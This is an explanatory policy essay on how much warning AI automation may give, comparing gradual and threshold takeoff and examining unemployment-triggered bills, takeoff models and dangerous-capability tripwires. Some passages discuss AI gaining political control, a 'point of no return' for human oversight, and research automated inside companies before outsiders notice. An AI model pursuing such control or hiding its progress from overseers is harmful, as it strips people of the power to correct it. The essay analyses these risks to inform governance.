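# How Much Warning Will AI Automation Give? Setting Governance Triggers Under Gradual and Threshold Pictures

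## Two pictures of automation and how a governance trigger works

A governance trigger is a condition that a government or company sets in advance, along with the response that follows if the condition is met. Unemployment insurance in the United States already works partly this way, with benefits lasting longer when unemployment passes a set rate. Since about 2023, AI companies and policy researchers have applied the idea to AI. Nobody knows when AI systems will become able to do serious harm or replace large numbers of workers, and safeguards cost money, so a plan that takes effect only when a warning sign appears is appealing. Its weakness is that the sign may be of little use if it appears only weeks, rather than years, before the trouble.

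Two US bills from 2026, neither of which is law, would tie policy to the unemployment rate. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three Democratic members of the House of Representatives introduced in August, would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, a company would pay on either the value of its tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or its revenue from AI services, whichever comes to more. The rates would start at 2% and 3% while unemployment is 5% or less, and rise as unemployment rises. The purpose, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), is to let the jobs programme grow along with the need for jobs. The second bill, from the Senate in October, would let unemployment benefits run for 52 weeks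 once unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports these terms and notes that widespread unemployment from AI has not yet appeared.

If AI displaces workers a few at a time, the House design is sensible. Unemployment rises slowly over several years, the tax rises with it, and the jobs programme has money and staff by the time it needs them. But suppose the first AI system good enough to replace an office worker outright is also good enough to replace nearly everyone who works at a computer. Until that system arrives, unemployment stays near its usual level and the tax stays at its floor, so the jobs programme is at its smallest when the layoffs begin.

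That group of workers is large, though estimates of its size vary. The research group Epoch AI used a language model to sort the tasks in a US database of occupations and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman estimated that 37% of jobs, accounting for about 46% of wages, could be done entirely remotely. In Epoch AI's data, only about 13% of occupations are ones where all five of the most important tasks can be done remotely. So a system confined to a computer could do about a third of the tasks in the economy and still leave work for a person in most occupations. The two pictures below differ in large part on whether employers could then dismiss that person.

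### The gradual picture and the threshold picture

On the gradual picture, AI automates a steadily growing share of tasks, and the economic effects become visible well before full automation. On the threshold picture, AI has a modest economic effect until it crosses some level of ability, and then its effect jumps. (AI companies also write "capability thresholds" into their safety policies, meaning the level of ability that a policy names as its trigger. That is a different use of the word, and a company can adopt capability thresholds while believing in the gradual picture.)

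The best-known precise version of the gradual picture comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a "slow takeoff" is more likely than a fast one. His reasoning was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform the world almost as much. According to the research project AI Impacts, Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise whether an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling.

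"Slow" is a relative term. The world economy has recently grown around 3% a year, but it would have to grow about 9% a year to double in eight years and about 19% to double in four. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" for a process lasting decades or centuries. If Christiano's version is true, there will be years of extraordinary growth to notice before the most extreme growth arrives, which is very useful for anyone designing a trigger.

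In a series of debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2021, the researcher Richard Ngo offered a general reason to expect the economy to move first, which is that at every stage people do what AI cannot. Suppose developing a drug takes forty kinds of task and AI can do four of them. People do the other thirty-six, and the work goes a little faster. Later AI can do twelve and people do twenty-eight. The work keeps speeding up, but there is no single day when AI takes it over. Ngo thought that culture had been a sharp threshold for early humans because no other intelligent species was around to supply the abilities they lacked, whereas AI will have humans to do so.

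Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come before stronger ones, but he denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He thought companies would use partial systems to do marginally new things, take the gain and stop there, while regulation and habit delayed anything more ambitious. He gave the example of vaccines. Scientists could already design one in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would change little, because approval takes most of the remaining time. He expected world output to stay roughly on trend until some AI was strong enough to get around such obstacles.

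The disagreement is partly about organisations. Gap-filling shows up in the statistics only if somebody rearranges the work so that people and machines can share it, which is slow. A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that can take over a remote employee's job with no redesign of the work around it. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues and works independently for weeks to finish a project. Aschenbrenner expected a "sonic boom" on the way to such an agent, because earlier models need a great deal of tedious integration before they become useful and the drop-in worker needs very little. If integration takes longer than the remaining improvement in the models, the drop-in worker will arrive while companies are still integrating the older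 systems and will make that effort unnecessary. The economic value of AI would then jump, even if the models improved steadily.

Aschenbrenner called this only plausible. If companies integrate models quickly, or if models improve slowly near the end, the jump shrinks and automation looks more like the gradual picture. "No redesign" is also a strong assumption. An agent that can do 95% of a job still needs a person for the rest, which is Ngo's argument applied to a single job.

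### The parts of a trigger

A trigger needs a signal to watch, a level at which it fires, a way of measuring the signal, someone with the authority to decide that the level has been reached, and a response. The House bill has all five. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, the signal is U-4, an official unemployment rate that also counts people who have given up looking because they believe there is no work for them, and the level is 5.0%. The government's regular labour statistics provide the measurement. Most of the decision follows from a formula, although the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. The response is a higher tax rate, which pays for competitive grants to states, schools, charities and others that hire people.

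U-4 rises in any recession, so the trigger can fire with no AI involved. Sudden mass displacement might itself count as an extraordinary national emergency, which would leave the tax to the Treasury's discretion in the case its sponsors have in mind.

Small choices in measurement can also delay a trigger. A 2025 proposal on unemployment benefits, summarised by the Office of Sen. Bennet (2025), would add 13 weeks of benefits when the three-month average unemployment rate, state or national, is at or above 5.5%. Averaging keeps one odd month from setting off the response, but it also slows the response to a real jump. If unemployment rose from 4% to 7% in one month and stayed there, the average would be 5.0% that month and 6.0% the next, so the trigger would fire a month late. The proposal would also extend benefits when the national average is at least half a percentage point above its lowest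 value in the preceding year. In the same example, that condition would be met in the first month, because the average would have risen by a full point. A trigger based on change can catch a jump sooner than one based on level, but with more false alarms.

The usual trigger for dangers that come from an AI model's abilities is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, set out its basic form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. In his worked example, X, which he calls the tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model has that ability may deploy it only if a determined user would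 reliably fail to get such coaching, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

Measuring whether a model has crossed the tripwire is the hard part. The ideal test would ask novices with an AI model and a laboratory to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that test. Researchers can substitute harmless materials for dangerous ones, which is slow and expensive, or quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which is quick. The quiz is easier than the real task, so a model that fails it is probably far from the tripwire. Passing shows much less, because answering questions falls well short of guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Quick tests therefore become less useful as a model nears the tripwire, which is when the developer most needs them. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the commitment takes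 effect when tests suggest the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

Karnofsky presents the if-then form as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never. The first group gets its safeguards soon, and the second gives up little beyond the cost of running tests. This compromise works for disagreements about when the capabilities will arrive, but it doesn't settle disagreements about how quickly they will develop. Two people who expect the tripwire to be crossed in the same year may still disagree about whether the tests will give three years' notice or three weeks'.

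### Warning time and response time

Warning time is the time between when a signal can first be seen and when the danger it indicates arrives. Response time is the time people need to confirm the signal, decide what to do and put the response in place. A trigger helps only if warning time exceeds response time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response takes eighteen months from first alarm to working safeguard. If the signal appears five years before the harm, the safeguard is ready three and a half years early. If the signal appears only six months before, the safeguard is a year late, however well its designers chose the signal and the level. Meeting this condition matters most for harms that nobody can undo. Unemployment benefits that are triggered too late leave people without help for a while but still do some good when they arrive, whereas security improvements made after thieves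 have copied a model can't undo the theft.

A buffer like Karnofsky's is a safety margin between the level at which the trigger fires and the level that people think dangerous. It does not guarantee any particular amount of time, because the time it gives is the size of the margin divided by the speed of progress. A margin that lasts a year at one speed lasts a month at twelve times that speed.

A developer that keeps its promise to delay, by stopping training or withholding a model, postpones the danger from that model and gains warning time, but it cannot delay a competitor's model. Governments that wait for unemployment to rise would not gain time from either of the bills above, which tax AI or support the jobless but do not halt layoffs.

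### Capability, use and harm

So far "sudden" has meant several different things. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. For triggers, it helps to split impact into the use of AI in the economy and the harm it causes. Any of these three can change gradually while another changes suddenly. The harm in the weapons example doesn't require economic adoption. A model could improve steadily without affecting employment figures, and one user could still cause the harm in an afternoon. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues more generally that the point of no return could come years before or years after economic growth picks up.

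Smooth capability can also produce what looks like a jump in the economy, without any sonic boom and without any delay in adoption. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the point with a simple sum. Assume that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Holding human output at 100 gives these figures around the year in which AI matches it:

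| Years from parity | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.8% |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| +1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output follows the same rule in every row. Yet four years before parity, its contribution to growth is below 1%, which an economist could mistake for an ordinary good year. Five years later, the economy is doubling annually. Total output rises by just under 98% in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, so this world narrowly fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

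The table's results depend on assuming perfect substitution, which Ngo's gap-filling argument in effect rejects for the early years. If AI and people are more productive together than apart, the first rows should show more growth than they do. Substitution also determines how far output rises afterwards. Epoch AI estimated the effect of using AI to multiply the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000. US output roughly doubles if remote and physical work substitute poorly for each other, because physical work becomes the bottleneck, but grows more than tenfold if they substitute easily. Epoch AI's author thought the larger figure more likely, mainly because output fell so little when a third of US workers went remote in 2020, though the small drop could also mean that much more work had been remote-capable all along.

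In the table, AI adds 5% to annual growth two years before parity. A government that uses this as its trigger and takes three years to respond would be ready a year after parity, when AI already produces three times as much as all human workers combined.

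## Estimating the warning time under each picture

An estimate of warning time needs a start point and an end point. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the researcher Tom Davidson starts counting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops when it could readily automate all of them. He calls this period "takeoff".

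AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and workflow, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who now does the task. The clock therefore measures what AI could do, and may run for some time before any company changes anything. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. If the starting point were 5%, one success such as self-driving cars could start the clock, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output was around $100 trillion a year and workers received about half of it, so AI that could do a fifth of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year if everyone used it wherever it was profitable.

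### How long a takeoff lasts

Davidson treats the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that developers need to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all. (Effective compute is training computation adjusted upward for better algorithms.) His best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he thinks anything from one to eight orders is plausible. The evidence is a loose mixture of biology and experience with existing AI systems.

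The speed of takeoff depends on whether people or AI do the research. In Davidson's simplest calculation, people do all of it, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and takeoff lasts eight years. Accounting more fully for the obstacles to human research raises this to twelve years. When Davidson then lets AI take over part of the research as it improves, takeoff shortens to five years. Across many runs of the model with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, the median was about three years. One run in ten gave less than ten months, and one in ten gave more than twelve years.

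These figures assume that AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows, and that developers reach full automation by scaling up current methods. The model also leaves out the delay between developing a system and deploying it. To allow for such gaps, Davidson kept his median at three years but widened the range using his own judgment, giving a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance of one longer than twenty years.

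The model is also three years old, and its median date for AI that can do all cognitive work was 2043. Many people now expect such AI much sooner. Within Open Philanthropy's framework, an earlier date usually goes with a shorter takeoff. If full automation is easy to reach, the gap between 20% and 100% automation is smaller, and a developer can close much of it just by moving more of the world's chips into one training run. The model's speed of progress may also have been too low. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* puts growth in training computation at about half an order of magnitude a year and progress in algorithms at another half. At that rate, four orders of magnitude take four years even if AI does none of the research.

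### What would show up in output

A three-year takeoff gives useful warning only if something visible happens during it. On the gradual picture, output grows visibly as AI takes over tasks. How much it grows depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is below one, tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits total output. A common choice is 0.5. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses this value in its main simulations. Epoch AI took the same value from studies of food and other goods and treats it as a pessimistic lower bound for remote and physical work.

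At an elasticity of one half, the arithmetic is the same as adding up the time each step of a job takes. For example, suppose ten people make one product at a time in ten steps, with one person and one hour to each step, so a product takes ten hours. AI then makes five of the steps instant and free. If the five displaced people can't do any other step, a product takes five hours and output doubles. If they can, two people work on each remaining step, each step takes half an hour, and a product takes two and a half hours, so output is four times the original.

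Suppose AI automates a share s of tasks, so that they take no time. The remaining tasks take 1 − s of the original time, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s) if displaced workers stay idle. If those workers move to the remaining tasks, each task also has 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)².

| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers cannot move | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
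|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

For this elasticity, these are upper bounds. Real AI needs chips, electricity and other capital, and companies don't all adopt it on the same day. Korinek and Suh show how much capital matters. If an economy has equal amounts of capital and labour, automating every task only doubles output, because the same capital has to stretch over more tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, output rises elevenfold. (If tasks are easier to substitute than the table assumes, the gains could be larger.)

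Epoch AI's lower estimate for remote work is that output roughly doubles, assuming that half of the displaced workers move to other tasks. Under the same assumption, with 34% of tasks automated, the formula gives a similar factor of 1.9.

The first row matters most for a trigger, since the economy in the later rows would be obviously abnormal. Davidson's rough figure of $10 trillion for the first 20% of tasks is a gain of only 10%, because it counts little more than the wages saved. If companies took ten years to realise the gain, a 10% gain would add about one percentage point to annual growth, which would look like a good decade, and a 56% gain would add about 4.6 points. The gains also come late, even though automation in the table is perfectly gradual. Automating the first 20% of tasks adds a quarter to a half to output, while going from 80% to 90% at least doubles it.

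Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to US history and let AI automate the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates in their model, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. The gain by 2040 amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over fourteen years. On that path, an official watching the growth rate for signs of automation would have nothing to act on for a very long time.

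### Why wages may fall late

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise and then fall as automation advances, so falling wages would be a late sign of harm to workers, even if they seem a more direct one. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers that value. The first effect is larger early on, and the second is larger later. In one of their examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are strong complements, wages climb steeply until AI has automated about 80% of tasks. Starting at about 83%, they fall by some 85%.

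With unlimited capital, workers would receive all the output, and their wages would follow the right-hand column of the table, rising a hundredfold at 90% automation, until AI automated the last task and wages suddenly collapsed. This is a limiting case, but it shows that wages can be booming when the economy is very close to full automation.

Korinek and Suh also simulated when wages would collapse. In a scenario where AI automates every task within five years, wages collapse after about three, so a trigger based on falling wages would fire at most two years before full automation. In their twenty-year scenario, wages grow slightly at first but still collapse before full automation. In another, wages collapse after a burst of automation and start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up and labor is scarce again. In that case, a government might regret having responded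 to the collapse with permanent measures. The dates depend on assumed rates of automation and saving, so the order of events is more reliable than the timing.

Employment might give no warning. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. People still have jobs in the long run, because their work frees computing power for other uses. Their wages settle at or below the cost of the computing needed to replace them, while their share of national income shrinks towards zero. Total output in that economy is what the computers produce plus what people produce. The table of AI and human output in the previous section assumed this sum from the start, but Restrepo derives it as the end point, after AI has automated all the work that growth depends on. The complements formula better describes the transition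 to that point. A government can't use either formula to tell how fast the transition is happening.

### How a jump could leave few traces

On the threshold picture, the early rows of the output table never appear in the statistics because companies don't get around to using the systems that would produce them. Aschenbrenner's sonic boom works this way, and companies' expectations could strengthen the effect. Managers who expect a drop-in remote worker in eighteen months have good reason not to start a two-year redesign around today's models, even if the redesign would automate a fifth of the work.

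Gains in reliability can also produce a jump. In *When will AI transform the economy*, Infante considers a firm that translates books. A person takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, which costs $18,000. A machine can translate it almost for free, and the firm can then pay a person $6,000 to check the result, plus the cost of redoing any wrong sentences. The firm could instead publish the machine's version unchecked and lose $50 of future business for each wrong sentence, a figure Infante admits is arbitrary. The table below uses these numbers and assumes that redoing a sentence costs as much as translating it from scratch.

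| Machine accuracy | Cheapest method | Cost per book, including lost business | Human hours per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | People only | $18,000 | 300 |
| 50% | Machine, then a human check | $15,000 | 250 |
| 80% | Machine, then a human check | $9,600 | 160 |
| 97% | Machine, then a human check | $6,540 | 109 |
| 98% | Machine only | $5,000 | 0 |

In Infante's version, savings begin at about 35% accuracy, reach roughly 20% at 50% accuracy, and grow steadily after that. Cost never really jumps, but human hours drop from 109 to none when the machine's accuracy improves by one percentage point. Until then, total employment at the firm might not fall at all, because cheaper translation could attract customers who couldn't afford it before, and the firm might translate enough extra books to keep all its staff.

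An observer would get plenty of warning from the hours spent per book but possibly none from the number of employed translators. Infante adds that real tasks vary in difficulty, which would smooth the drop. The last few points of accuracy may also take years. Waymo's cars could complete demonstration drives in 2010, but the company needed about a decade and a half to make them reliable enough to remove the safety driver. In an industry like that, humans and machines share the work long enough for anyone to notice.

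Both of these arguments concern systems that already exist in weaker form, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the jump to come from a kind of AI that doesn't yet work. He thinks that today's language models will not lead to AI that can do everything people can, but that a design closer to how the human brain learns eventually will. Once researchers get such a design to do anything impressive, he expects it to need very little further work to reach superhuman ability. Nobody deploys a method that doesn't work, so the design would have almost no economic effect beforehand. Since 2023, language models have kept taking over work that sceptics thought out of reach, which counts against Byrnes's claim about their limits. But a better design could still turn up, perhaps found by language models doing research, and Davidson's model assumes that this won't happen.

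Kokotajlo reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a jump in ability. He starts from the "point of no return", the time when people lose most of their power to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, each after its own delay, and he sees no reason for the delays to match. Speeding up the world economy means automating many jobs, so the AI must be cheaper than the people who do them, and companies have to build factories and displace established competitors. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to gain political control. As a historical parallel, he notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

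Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive and warns against relying on the parallel. In one of his scenarios, annual GDP growth jumps from 3% to 300% only after control has been lost, so it gives no warning. The warning comes instead from the many profitable AI products, smaller accidents and public alarm in the years before.

The main counterargument is that technologies spread slowly, however quickly they improve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and organisations adopting those products. They argue that people, companies and laws determine how quickly adoption happens, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. If Narayanan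 and Kapoor are right, even a drop-in AI worker would face liability rules, security reviews and managers who want a trial first, so automation would increase gradually instead of suddenly.

This is a good argument against expecting sudden mass unemployment, but it is less reassuring about harms that don't depend on adoption, such as the theft or misuse of a model. Jones makes the related point that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the risks, because someone who breaks one link can damage the whole chain. His example is a person who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Slow adoption would not stop that person, and it also delays the economic signs that might prompt a government to prepare.

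### From takeoff length to warning time

The effect of slow adoption is easy to work out. Start the clock when AI becomes able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, and assume that the danger arrives when takeoff ends. The economy registers the first 20% only after companies have put the AI to use, which is the adoption lag. Officials learn of it only after statisticians have collected and published the figures, which is the reporting lag. Therefore:

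economic warning time = takeoff length − adoption lag − reporting lag

If takeoff takes three years, adoption lags by two years and reporting adds another six months, there are six months of warning. If takeoff takes one year and the lags are the same, there is no warning, because the figures change eighteen months after the danger arrives. A two-year adoption lag is not pessimistic, since Davidson's definition of "readily" already allows a year for organisations that make the change a priority, and many organisations will not prioritise it.

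Applying the same two lags to the spread of results in the Open Philanthropy model gives the following.

| Position in Davidson's runs, from shortest takeoff to longest | Takeoff length | Economic warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.8 years | none (1.7 years late) |
| 20th percentile | 1.2 years | none (1.3 years late) |
| Median | 2.9 years | 0.4 years |
| 80th percentile | 7.6 years | 5.1 years |
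| 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 10 years |

In a little under half of the runs, there is no economic warning. If a response takes eighteen months, takeoff has to last at least four years for the response to be ready in time, and rough interpolation suggests that takeoff is shorter than that in about three runs in five. These proportions are only as reliable as the model, but they suggest that relying on economic triggers is risky even on a fairly gradual view of AI progress.

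Different start and end points can lengthen or shorten the estimated warning. If officials could detect the automation of 5% of tasks, the warning would start earlier and last longer. But if the danger is a model that can coach someone through building a weapon, that model may arrive well before AI can do every cognitive task, and the warning would be shorter. Testing models directly for safety avoids the adoption lag.

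For unemployment, the formula needs a correction because the harm occurs only after companies adopt the AI. If adoption takes two years at both the start and the end of takeoff, the two delays cancel, and a three-year takeoff gives two and a half years of warning. The drop-in worker reduces the warning because it shortens only the second delay. If companies need two years to adopt the early systems but only six months to adopt the drop-in worker, the warning falls to one year.

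The two pictures differ on how quickly companies will adopt AI. Two people can agree that AI will take three years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them and still disagree about how much warning there will be. One expects companies to adopt the early systems within a year, which would make the change gradual. The other expects adoption to take four years, so the drop-in worker would arrive before the early systems have had a noticeable effect. Tests of AI models alone won't settle this disagreement because it is about companies.

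### If AI does the research

So far we have assumed a fixed length of takeoff. But in Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff shortened from twelve years to five only because AI helped with the research, and AI research may be easier to automate than most other work. In many of his runs, AI has already taken over much of the research at AI companies by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy. If we measure takeoff from that 20% mark, progress is already unusually fast when it begins.

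*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how automating AI research could feed on itself. Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces even better systems. The paper focuses on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

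Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality eventually doubles when the research workforce doubles. In the simplest model, once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality also doubles the workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace. If r is below 1, progress slows down because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce.

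Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research from historical data, and their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the figures behind these estimates. In their projection, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes four and a half months, roughly the recent pace, and the ninth takes about two weeks. All nine take seventeen months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

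At today's pace, nine doublings would take a little over forty months. If going from 20% to 100% took nine doublings, all from software, the formula above would give about ten months of economic warning without the feedback. With the feedback, the economic figures would arrive about a year after takeoff had ended.

The estimates of r used in this calculation are uncertain. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one as far as 0.38, so the data don't rule out a loop that fades. Ho and Whitfill had to use the number of people publishing in a field as a stand-in for research effort. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress they credit to research may have come from more computing, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low.

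Chan and colleagues also discuss frictions that a single value of r doesn't capture. Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If their experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not sustain the acceleration. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow this way. Data could also run short, though this is less of a risk in AI research than in biology, because an AI agent can change code, run it and learn from the result within hours. A few tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest, as weak links do in the wider economy.

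A large training run can also take three months or more. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, progress would stop accelerating at the third doubling, when it would be only one and a half times as fast as today. Nine doublings would then take about twenty-nine months instead of seventeen. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, so three months may not be a firm limit, but nobody has shown how much time this can save.

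Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off the loop, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They also point out that companies use these systems internally first, so research could become heavily automated before anyone outside could tell. An AI company that uses its own systems has almost no adoption lag, and the extra research would barely show up in GDP until the company sold the results.

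## Finding out which picture existing commitments assume

To avoid the delay in GDP figures, a trigger has to depend on AI models or the pace of AI research. The leading AI companies have written such triggers into their safety policies, and several governments have based laws on those policies. Each trigger can still work under one picture of automation and fail under the other. A commitment assumes the gradual picture if it gives enough warning when AI's effects build up gradually but too little when they jump. It assumes the threshold picture if it detects the arrival of one decisive ability but misses harm that builds up beforehand. Companies and legislatures rarely state these assumptions, so readers have to infer them from the wording.

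### Four questions to ask of any commitment

1. Does the signal appear before the danger or after it?
2. Does someone judge a single model, or a change that has built up over time?
3. How far can capability move between two measurements?
4. Must the safeguard be ready before the trigger fires?

The House bill that would tax AI companies according to the unemployment rate clearly assumes the gradual picture. Unemployment rises only after people have lost their jobs, and it reflects thousands of separate decisions by employers rather than any particular model. The government publishes the rate monthly, and a company could release a system able to replace whole occupations between two reports. The bill's jobs programme also wouldn't be ready in advance.

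A developer that tests a model before releasing it can find a dangerous ability before anyone is harmed, even if the ability appeared suddenly. But someone has to decide in advance which ability matters. If the harm comes from many partial abilities combined, it may occur without any single model setting off the trigger.

Readiness matters most, because a safeguard that already exists can be used almost immediately. If a developer must either have the safeguard in place or stop work until it does, a sudden jump in ability causes a delay rather than a disaster. This works under both the gradual and threshold pictures, provided that somebody notices the jump.

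### Karnofsky's six tripwires

The tripwire in Karnofsky's worked example, coaching a novice to build a catastrophic weapon, is one of six he has proposed. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes them roughly as follows.

| Tripwire | What the AI would be able to do |
|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advise someone with a college education but no deep expertise as well as a human expert could, giving them a substantial chance of success |
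| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Raise several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 |
| Cyber operations | Raise a moderately resourced state programme to the level of the best intelligence services |
| Software vulnerabilities | Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new security flaws or ways to exploit them |
| Persuasion | Dramatically increase the number of people persuaded per dollar |
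| AI research | Do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress by any mechanism |

The weapons, cyber and persuasion tripwires all concern what one model could do for its users, so a developer can test for the ability before release. For each, Karnofsky suggests a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. To test persuasion, for example, campaign experts would try to use the model to win votes more cheaply than television advertising or canvassing does, and a randomised experiment would show whether they had succeeded. A model that did well might still be harmless in practice, but no harder practical test would be left, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

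These tripwires fit a threshold picture of harm, in which there is little danger below some level of ability and a great deal above it. An AI that made weapons slightly easier to build for thousands of people would not set them off. This is partly because of how Karnofsky chose them. He imagines AI as a remote worker who can write code and use the internet but can't be physically present, and asks what could happen if a model matched a human expert and people could copy it at will. He also keeps only dangers that would remain large after society had seen the ability and reacted, so a harm that starts small and gives people time to adapt is unlikely to make the list. Fraud, for example, is a doubtful candidate because banks would improve their defences after early incidents.

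The AI research tripwire is different because it has two parts. The first covers AI that can replace researchers, which Karnofsky expects would bring a large jump. He estimates that such AI could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers and engineers to a top company, whose main teams each had at most a few hundred in 2024. The second part covers AI that complements researchers with different abilities, speeding up progress without replacing anyone. Developers would detect this by comparing the pace of progress with that of 2022–2024, so they would see the acceleration only after it had begun.

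Karnofsky doesn't fix an interval between tests. He offers limit evals partly as a backstop in case AI improves quickly, but a test that takes a year to prepare works as a backstop only if someone starts preparing it early. He is firmer on readiness, because he intends the tripwires for if-then commitments. He calls the whole list a sketch and discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic. Anthropic's own threshold for automated research has the same two parts.

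### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold for automated research extends to fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic assesses only research on AI itself. It will consider the threshold crossed in either of two situations:

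- **Replacement.** Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration.** AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, or Anthropic expects them to, and it is plausible that the automation of research accounts for much of the change.

The replacement test fits the threshold picture. Models that did 90% of the research would not meet it, no matter how much they sped up the work. By the formula in the previous section, automating 90% of an organisation's tasks could raise its output up to tenfold, even if the displaced staff did no other work. On the gradual picture, progress could therefore become very fast while the company still needed some of its researchers. The replacement test works as a warning on its own only if little happens before the last researcher becomes replaceable.

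The factor of five gives it a small safety margin. AI of a given ability tends to get cheaper, so models that cost five times as much as the staff may soon cost the same. If costs fell tenfold a year, the margin would last about eight months. Karnofsky's version would be triggered later because it requires AI to cost about as much as the staff.

Anthropic illustrates the acceleration test with an ordinary year in which developers triple the computing power they use for training and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, effective compute must grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in that year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

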